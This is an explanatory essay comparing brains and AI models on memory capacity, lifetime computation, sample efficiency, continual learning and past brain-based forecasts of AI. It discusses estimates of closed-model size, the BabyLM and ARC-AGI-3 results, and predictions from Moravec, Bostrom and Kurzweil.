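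Li compiled 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Some ask for the year an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research field and one piece of work. Li set the levels using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to a model's level if that model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. The hardest level contains questions that none of the six could answer.

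Li then tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, so a closed model's size can be estimated from its score. To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90% range for a new estimate extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

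| Model (company) | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

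Each percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by about 16%. The estimates also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. Successive versions of Claude Opus appear to shrink from 1.3 trillion parameters to 0.24 trillion, but Li attributes this to more frequent refusals by the later versions. Refusals also rose between two earlier Anthropic models, from 15% of the questions at the fifth level for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4. For models that often refuse, Li's estimate is therefore closer to a minimum.

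The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found two serious problems. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but Li's program raised negative scores at each level to zero, although the paper said it did not. This helped small models, which gave more wrong answers, so accuracy seemed to rise more slowly with size than it did, and a high score implied an enormous model. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged 131 questions ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers had the same name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which they also warned against treating as reliable.

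Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. In the reply, estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the comparison models. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 doubtful questions. But without the penalty, the estimate was 7.6 trillion in the reply and 4.7 trillion in the revision, so the published range may still understate the uncertainty. Only a couple of the open models used for comparison had a trillion parameters or more, so any estimate above that size is largely an extrapolation. Kimi K3, which came out after the models in Li's comparison, would be a good test.

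Li's results for open models are more useful. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token, as the biography experiments would lead us to expect. Newer models also did no better than older ones of the same size at recalling obscure facts. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to overturn that finding, without success.

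### From parameters to brains

A model with 10^12 parameters at 2 bits each holds 2 × 10^12 bits (250 gigabytes). That is 2,000 times Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits and about 1/235 of the 4.7 × 10^14 bits estimated for the brain's synapses. The table gives the same calculation for other model sizes. The first row uses the largest size in the biography experiments, and the last uses Li's uncertain estimate.

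| Model | Parameters | Content at 2 bits each | Multiple of Landauer's estimate | Share of 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest biography model | 5 × 10^8 | 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) | 1 | 1/470,000 |
| Trillion-parameter model | 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 bits (250 gigabytes) | 2,000 | 1/235 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^12 bits (700 gigabytes) | 5,600 | 1/84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 × 10^12 | 9.4 × 10^12 bits (1.2 terabytes) | 9,400 | 1/50 |

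Even under much less favourable assumptions, a trillion-parameter model would hold more than Landauer's estimate. It would hold 1,000 times as much at 1 bit per parameter, the figure for facts seen 100 times, and 50 times as much at 0.05 bits, the result with junk text. The calculation also supports Byrnes's guess that GPT-3's parameters would compress to 100 gigabytes. At 2 to 3.6 bits each, its 175 billion parameters would hold 44 to 79 gigabytes.

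These calculations extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Kimi K3 has 5,600 times as many parameters as the largest model trained on biographies, and the random-sequence models were smaller still. However, Morris and colleagues used their capacity figure to predict how easily an outsider could tell whether a passage had been in a model's training data. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the predicted scores were 55, 75 and 95 out of 100, and the observed scores were 55, 71 and 96. This is indirect evidence that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size, at least up to 1.5 billion parameters. Li's data extend to 1.6 trillion parameters, but they measure the percentage of questions answered correctly, which does not give a number of bits.

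The comparison with synapses is also uneven because the 2 bits per parameter are what a trained network can recall, while the 4.7 bits per synapse are the most that a synapse of a given size could hold. Theoretical results for usable memory give much lower ratios. If synapses store 0.14 bits each, as in a Hopfield network, 10^14 of them hold as much as 7 trillion parameters, only 2.5 times as many as Kimi K3 has. If they store 1 bit each, they hold as much as 50 trillion parameters, or 18 times as many as Kimi K3 has. At 4.7 bits, the equivalent is 235 trillion parameters, or 84 times as many. Ten times as many synapses would multiply each of these parameter counts and ratios by ten.

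Facts are also only part of what a person or a model learns. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, support skills such as reasoning, or handle language, though nobody can yet assign individual parameters to one group. These abilities seem to improve at different rates. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult test that depends heavily on reasoning, open models of a fixed size gained about two percentage points a month, while their recall of obscure facts hardly changed. Two models that hold the same number of facts can therefore differ greatly in what they can do with them. Landauer's estimate also leaves out skills.

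It is also not established how many synapses one parameter is equivalent to. If Byrnes is right that the brain needs separate synapses to do the same work in different places, one parameter may be equivalent to several synapses. But an ordinary parameter has no equivalent of the internal states that may protect a synapse's old memories, so a model that kept learning as a person does might need many more parameters to retain the same number of facts.

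## Learning experiments: how much experience and computation people and machines need

Training the largest AI models probably takes hundreds of times as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, and these models are trained on about a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears. By those measures machines can already do more learning than people, but they learn much less from each word. They also do most of their learning before anyone uses them, while people keep learning all their lives.

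Researchers can separately measure how much total computation a learner uses, how much it learns from a given amount of experience (sample efficiency), and how well it can gain lasting knowledge during use without losing older knowledge (continual learning).

### Computation over a lifetime

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain, and summarised his conclusions in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary.

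A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith estimated only the rate, but some forecasts of AI progress are based on this multiplication.

Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the signals between cells. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 pulses a second from each neuron, synapses receive between 10^13 and 10^15 pulses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each pulse gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when the neurons fire adds another amount in the same range, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith thought the changes involved in learning would plausibly fit within that range too, but he called them a significant source of uncertainty. This especially weakens the lifetime figure, which is supposed to cover decades of learning.

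Another method estimates the computation needed to match the brain by scaling up from a program that does part of the brain's work. One image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Carlsmith's middle case, whose inputs he called "very made-up", assumes that a program as good as a person at this task would need 100 times as much computation, and that the task uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. Matching the whole brain would then take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

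Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, under a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Landauer who measured memory). An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This suggests an upper limit on the computing power a computer would need to match the brain, but not a strict one, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP at all.

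The table multiplies each of Open Philanthropy's published ranges by 10^9 seconds. The last row uses AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) and the observation that supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS.

| Method | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Retina, simple edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 | 10^21 to 10^24 |
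| Retina, neural network models | 10^16 to 10^20 | 10^25 to 10^29 |
| Visual cortex, image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^22 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Energy limit | 7 × 10^21 | 7 × 10^30 |
| Communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |

The largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 times the central estimate for a lifetime of brain activity and five times the top of the range based on signals between cells. A lifetime of brain activity would exceed Grok 4's training only if the brain needed more than 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Smaller models have also passed the central estimate. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, using 32 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or three times the central estimate.

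In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argued that even 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit, which would reduce a lifetime to 10^23 FLOP. He thinks Carlsmith's main method estimates the computation needed to imitate neurons, whereas an engineer who understood how the brain learns could program that method directly. He gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a processor of about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times as fast. Imperfect copies that played the same games ran well on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. The example shows how much computation an exact imitation can waste, but people knew what the console was supposed to do, and nobody can yet say which details of a neuron can be left out.

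One of Google's existing TPU v7 pods can do about 2.1 × 10^19 operations a second, so at full speed it would take about 13 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. In practice, programs use only part of a pod's capacity, so a few days is more realistic. If a machine still can't learn what a person learns, the reason is probably not a lack of computation.

Byrnes also compared the computation needed for learning with the computation needed to use what was learned. Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. For AI, he quoted an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that the same ratio might be several hundred million. The ratio for Kimi K2 is lower, at roughly 440,000. If the model processed one token every 0.3 seconds, the time Byrnes allowed for a thought, a year's work would come to about 10^8 tokens. Each token takes three times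 as much computation in training as in use, but most of the gap between training and a year's work comes from the amount of text in the training data.

### Training on a child's ration of words

Children hear roughly ten million words a year, or about 100 million in ten years. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which would take a child more than a million years to hear at that rate.

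The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much language models can learn from at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The most common test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

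In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that the leading model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual adults score about 90%. Adults are a fair comparison because by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children seem to process syntax much as adults do. However, the human baseline comes from only 20 people, who each judged 335 pairs, and their combined judgment reached 96%.

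GPT-BERT does well partly because of how it is trained. It learns to predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, but also to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 scored only 75% after training on 100 million words, less than another fill-in-the-blank model scored after training on 10 million. A better training method can therefore help more than a tenfold increase in text, at least on this test.

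The gap between models and people is larger for rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving "is", the first verb of that kind, would produce "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children did not follow the correct rule. On a test built around such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words. Increasing that to 50 million hardly helped it form questions.

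Results from 2025 suggest that progress is uneven. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new model in the 100-million-word category beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, on the overall average, although new models did beat it in the 10-million-word category. Using more computation made no clear difference in either category. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they did worse than Llama and people on broader tests of language understanding. In a separate study at the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

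Official results for 2026 were not yet due in early October, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) scheduled the workshop for the last week of that month. Yang, Zhu and colleagues, who work on the leading entry, reported in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) that the highest public score in the 10-million-word category on 8 September was 42.25. An automated research system called Qiushi Engine developed their entry. The best score from any other team was 41.80. These scores average nine very different measures, including how well a model predicts human reading times, so they are not the percentage of a language that a model knows. The individual scores are more informative: among the leading models, grammar scores ranged from 67% to 73%, while scores for everyday physical knowledge ranged from 36% to 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%.

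A model can learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but very little common sense. That makes sense if grammar contains little information. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess was about 700 bits for grammar and 12 million bits for word meanings. Much of what commercial models gain from their extra text is knowledge of the world, including many facts that no single person knows.

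Language models need many repetitions to learn a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had reached only half their storage capacity after seeing each fact 100 times, whereas Standing's students recognised about two-thirds of the 10,000 photographs they had seen once. Recognising a picture is much easier than reciting a birth date, so we can't use these results to calculate exactly how many more repetitions models need than people, but people can clearly learn some things from a single exposure.

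### What the word count leaves out

The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because children also learn by seeing what their parents point at, handling objects, and getting answers when they speak. If the senses collect 10^9 bits a second, a child takes in about 10^17 bits in the waking hours of the first five years. At one bit per character, Kimi K2's training text contains about 6 × 10^13 bits, less than a thousandth as much. But if only 10 bits a second reach the parts of the brain that matter for learning, the child takes in about 10^9 bits, and the model gets more than 50,000 times as much. Nobody has measured how much people learn from sights and sounds they never act on, so it is unclear which comparison is better.

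BabyLM's organisers tried to give models some visual experience by releasing a collection of pictures with text, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). This has not helped so far. In 2025 the organisers' two standard models trained on pictures and text scored 55.8 and 54.7 on language tasks, while a text-only GPT-2 scored 55.4. The only new entry did worse. This is weak evidence that sight is useless for learning language, because captioned photographs are very different from what a child sees. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held the models back. Children born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot be essential.

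In other ways the competition is too generous to the models. Until 2025 entrants could train a model on the same text as many times as they liked. The rules now allow up to ten passes, so a model in the larger category can still process a billion words. A child hears each conversation once, though she may remember it and think about it later. The texts also include film subtitles and encyclopedia articles. Only about 10% of one winning model's training text was speech addressed to children, and another winner's text contained none.

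GPT-2 models did equally well on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or of Wikipedia. Presenting simple sentences before difficult ones didn't reliably help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models probably learn differently from children, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to the things that matter to children. Speech addressed to children may also matter less than people think. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn their language.

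Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a model usually starts with random parameters. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be, because what they hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars. If BabyLM models reached human scores without such constraints, that would refute his argument. Bazin and colleagues point out that the models haven't done so, but that this doesn't prove the constraints are necessary.

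The genome a child inherits has room for only 6 × 10^9 bits (750 megabytes), far too little to set 10^14 synapses one by one. Genes could still specify which regions connect, what babies pay attention to and how synapses change. Some people think this inheritance amounts to the result of millions of lifetimes of learning, which engineers would find very hard to reproduce. Byrnes disagrees, and expects that a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error once they knew the general method.

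### Connections in place of experience

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed another explanation for why people can learn from so little experience. A person has about 10^14 synapses but lives for only a few billion seconds, so the brain has many connections and little experience with which to adjust them. Language models have far fewer connections and learn from far more text. Hinton suggested that the brain's way of learning is good at getting a lot from little experience, while the standard method of training AI models is good at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections.

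The table shows the size of the difference. It counts only words as experience, and it counts each text once, even if the model is trained on it many times.

| Learner | Adjustable connections | Words | Connections per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of ten | 10^14 | 10^8 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-BERT, smaller category | 3.1 × 10^7 | 10^7 | 3 |
| GPT-BERT, larger category | 1.2 × 10^8 | 10^8 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 0.09 |

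BabyLM therefore doesn't test Hinton's explanation. Its models get a child's supply of words but have about a millionth of a child's connections.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, reached a similar conclusion from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's errors to its size and training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to the results of more than 400 language models:

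L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is the average error in predicting the next token. A company with a fixed computation budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best.

At that ratio, a brain with 10^14 synapses would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. If a person gets one token's worth of experience every 0.3 seconds, this would take about 20 million years. Byrnes summarises Shulman as similarly arguing that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before that. Evolution could give people more synapses but not millions of years of life. On this argument, people would be large networks that stop training very early, which would also explain why the human ratio of learning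 to working is only about 20.

Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the explanation, because he doesn't believe the brain's memory is as large as the argument requires. On his upper limit of 100 gigabytes, and at 2 bits per parameter, the brain would match a model with 400 billion parameters. The ideal training time would fall to about 76,000 years, still much longer than a life. With Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits, it would be about 95 years. So his objection succeeds only if the brain's effective size is close to what memory experiments measure, and not if spare synapses help it learn.

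He also points out that people's skills tend to level off with practice, whereas someone who had completed only a tiny fraction of her ideal training should keep improving for as long as she practised. He admits this evidence is hard to interpret, because ageing also affects performance.

He remains unsure whether a law for language models applies to the cortex at all, and the formula itself gives a reason for doubt. If a model reads only 100 million tokens, the last term is 2.4, so the error cannot fall below about 4.05 however many parameters the model has. An error of 4.05 is equivalent to choosing among 57 equally likely tokens, compared with 6 for a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. By this formula, an infinitely large model with a child's supply of text would predict no better than a model with 4 million parameters and unlimited text.

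The formula may be inaccurate for so little text, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on billions of tokens. But the calculation suggests that extra connections are a poor substitute for experience in current networks. If the brain does use extra connections to make up for limited experience, it must learn by a method that gets much more out of them. Training a language model with 10^14 parameters by today's methods would therefore not be enough to match it.

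One of Byrnes's readers combined the two ideas. He guessed that brains hold a hundredth to a thousandth as much information as large language models, and that they use their extra connections partly to learn from less data and partly to cope with unreliable neurons and very little energy. Nobody has tested how many of the connections serve each purpose.

### Why new learning damages old knowledge

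Although a person who learns Spanish doesn't forget how to cook, a neural network can lose an old skill while learning an unrelated one, because the same parameters serve both. This is known as catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two weights, w1 and w2, can show how learning a second task can make a network forget the first. The network multiplies each of its two inputs by the matching weight and adds the results. In the first task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2. Training starts with both weights at 0 and ends with both at 1. In the second task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 0. Only w1 affects this answer, so training reduces w1 to 0 and leaves w2 at 1. The network now gives 1 instead of 2 on the first task. Setting w1 to 0 and w2 to 2 would solve both tasks, but training on the second task doesn't change w2.

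The most reliable remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, alternating between the tasks leads to weights of 0 and 2. AI companies do this on a vast scale when they train a new model on old and new text together. Storing the old text is easy, but processing it again takes too much computation to do each time a user mentions something new.

Engineers can also penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks. This reduces forgetting but makes new tasks harder to learn. In the example, w1 would stop between 0 and 1, and both answers would be partly wrong. Another approach is to freeze the original parameters and train a small set of additional ones. This preserves the original model as a fallback, but the additions can still interfere with what it does.

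Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model forgot when they taught it new facts. After ordinary training of all its parameters, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. Training a small set of additional parameters instead reduced the score by 71%. The researchers then used a model with a large internal table of memory entries and changed only the entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. It learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%. Even an 11% loss would soon become serious if it happened every week.

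Yang and colleagues describe a smaller success from 2026, in which Qiushi Engine continued training its BabyLM model on passages where the answer depended on information further back in the text. To protect existing abilities, it also trained the model to keep its earlier predictions on ordinary text. Both models trained this way did better across the nine measures than those given ordinary further training, although the published overall score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25. In simpler experiments, the system found that a network could recover its performance on familiar examples and still be unable to apply the same skill to new ones, so a test that reuses old questions can underestimate forgetting.

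The brain may also keep its memories partly by replaying old examples or protecting important weights. In Benna and Fusi's model, synapses get a form of this protection by changing at several speeds. Ordinary neural network parameters lack it, so training can change one that has been useful for months as easily as one set a moment ago.

### What context and notes can replace

Commercial models avoid the problem mostly by keeping their parameters fixed. The information a model needs for a conversation goes into its context window, the text it can take into account when it produces the next token. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it immediately, but the knowledge lasts only as long as the explanation stays in the window.

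Learning from a few examples is a real and fast form of learning, but models can do it only after a lot of training. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that puts the necessary amount at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the number of words a child hears in ten years. They found that BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn this way.

A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or roughly what a child hears in four weeks. For anything longer, a program can condense the older text, which engineers call compaction, or save notes in a file or database and search them later. Notes work well for facts such as a customer's address or the outcome of last month's meeting, but less well for skills. A surgeon who lost all memory of her training could not operate by looking up what she had written about it. Rereading notes before every task also uses computation each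 time, and notes help only if the model recorded the right thing and retrieves it when needed.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how well a system learns in an environment it has never seen. It consists of two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The number of actions matters as well as the result, so trying everything at random is a poor strategy.

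People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. The best model in March scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the program that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it becomes too long. A person playing under the standard conditions would have to forget her train of thought every few moves and rely on her notes.

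Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at the maximum setting. The full test cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 without it. On games Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

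OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories had tripled the scores of the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six with the two settings on.

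The standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. News reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The adapter result is more relevant to whether a machine can learn these games at all, because people are allowed to remember what they were thinking.

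ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This figure almost certainly comes from the adapter. Astra often wrote down the rules of a game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

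That is strong evidence against the claim that machines always need far more experience than people. In a new game of this kind, Astra now learns from fewer moves than most adults do. But the adults already have decades of experience with objects, puzzles and perhaps computer games, and Astra already has its training. The result shows that a machine can learn efficiently once it knows a great deal, not that it can acquire that knowledge from as little experience as a child has.

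The games are also too short to test continual learning. Astra keeps what it discovers in its context, and its parameters don't change while it plays. Cousineau still had much of his skill at visual search 22 years after he first practised it. In a comparable test, a machine would learn a series of games, spend months on other work, and then play the first game again without any record of it.

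## Past forecasts based on brain comparisons, and how they turned out

Since the 1980s, forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating when computers would match the brain. Their predicted dates for the hardware have mostly held up well, but the dates for AI itself are harder to judge because, apart from one that has failed, most are around 2030 or later.

### Forecasts from 1988 to 2005

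In 1988, Merkle inferred from Landauer's estimate of human memory, 10^9 bits, that existing hardware was nearly sufficient. He was right about memory almost at once, since supercomputers in 1990 had about a billion bytes, eight times Landauer's figure. But he gave no date, and he offered no way to tell when anyone would know how to organise that hardware.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on the brain's processing speed instead of its memory. According to Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain at 10^13 operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed, and AI would reach human level, by about 2010. Supercomputers were that fast by 2010, but AI had not reached human level. Yudkowsky writes that the hardware arrived in 2008, though it probably came several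 years earlier, because the fastest supercomputer already did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second at the end of 1997 and speeds were doubling every 12 to 18 months.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, raised the estimate tenfold. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A program needed roughly 100 instructions for each signal, so matching the retina would take

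10^6 signals × 100 instructions × 10 updates a second = 10^9 instructions a second

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave a figure of 10^14 instructions a second for the brain. He checked this against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chips did the work of about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov applied to chess.

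Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy shows how much an estimate for the brain based on the retina depends on the scaling factor. The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of between a thousand and a million, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion, since it adapts to different lighting, for example.

Moravec believed that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computing power was doubling every year in the late 1990s, and he expected to see such machines in the 2020s. His forecast was good for arithmetic. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a $10,000 graphics processor could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and if prices fall tenfold every four years, the same speed would cost $1,000 in 2024. But Moravec also wanted one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, and 100 terabytes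 of high-bandwidth memory still costs millions of dollars.

His description of how robots would learn has proved more accurate than most of the dates forecast in this field. He expected large computers "at the factory" to work through big training sets and distil the results into programs, which the makers would copy into many cheaper machines. AI companies now train and distribute their models in much the same way.

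In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as his low estimate of the brain's computing power. For his high estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach the low estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024.

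Those ranges were accurate. Fugaku, installed in 2020, performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the top speed had doubled about every 15 months since Bostrom wrote. At a steady pace, the top speed would have passed 10^14 FLOP/s around 2005 and 10^17 FLOP/s around 2018.

Bostrom was wrong about which part of the hardware would be scarce. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, while a synapse that handles 100 signals a second seemed to need only about one byte. He concluded that speed would be the limit rather than memory, and repeated this in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. Chip designers then increased arithmetic speed much more than memory capacity. Google's TPU v7 has one byte of high-bandwidth memory for every 12,000 operations a second. It would take 44 of these chips to match Bostrom's high estimate of the brain's arithmetic speed, but about 2,600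 to hold one byte for each of the 5 × 10^14 synapses he assumed.

Bostrom also expected researchers to get the software by imitating the brain. He doubted that backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to its contribution to the network's error, would work well in networks of more than a few thousand neurons, but engineers now use it to train models with trillions of parameters. His main prediction was that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive in the first third of this century. That period ends around 2033, so the prediction is still open.

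In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, quoted in Grace 2015), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. He expected computers to match the brain by about 2020 and AI to do so by about 2030. In 2020, the supercomputer Fugaku reached 40 times his figure, and 100 graphics processors, costing about $1 million in total, could match it.

### A brain for $3 an hour

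Katja Grace of AI Impacts calculated what these estimates implied at 2015 prices. She converted Moravec's figure to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Computing cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour for each FLOP/s, so enough hardware to match a brain cost $3 an hour. On that estimate, such hardware had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009. The robot revolution should already have started if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software.

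It hadn't, so either Moravec's figure was too low or hardware wasn't enough. Grace could not tell which, because other estimates were so much higher. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain, that is, to copy its workings in software. The three levels of detail that experts at their workshop found most plausible needed 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, which would cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. These figures don't contradict Moravec's, because an emulation may well need more computation than a machine that only has to perform as well as a brain.

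Grace also disagreed with Moravec about price. She estimated that a machine that could replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million. His $1,000 machine, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost $0.16 an hour. With prices falling tenfold every four years, hardware reaches her price 12 years before his, even with the same estimate of the brain.

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in the same year that Kurzweil had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. Experiments had shown that a neuron's dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own. Dettmers compared a single neuron to a small image-recognition network, which would raise the estimate by many orders of magnitude. He thought a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

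Dettmers may be right about neurons. Carlsmith cites a detailed model of one neuron's behaviour that could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But as Byrnes argued, a machine may not need to imitate neurons to do their job. The fifteen accelerators that can together hold Kimi K3 perform about 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second at the TPU v7's speed, less than a twenty-thousandth of 10^21. Kimi K3 is not equal to a person, but it does a great deal that, by Dettmers's argument, should require far larger machines.

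### From an uncertain brain to an uncertain date

The time until hardware matches the brain depends on the logarithm of the gap:

years to wait = years per tenfold improvement × log10(FLOP/s needed / FLOP/s affordable now)

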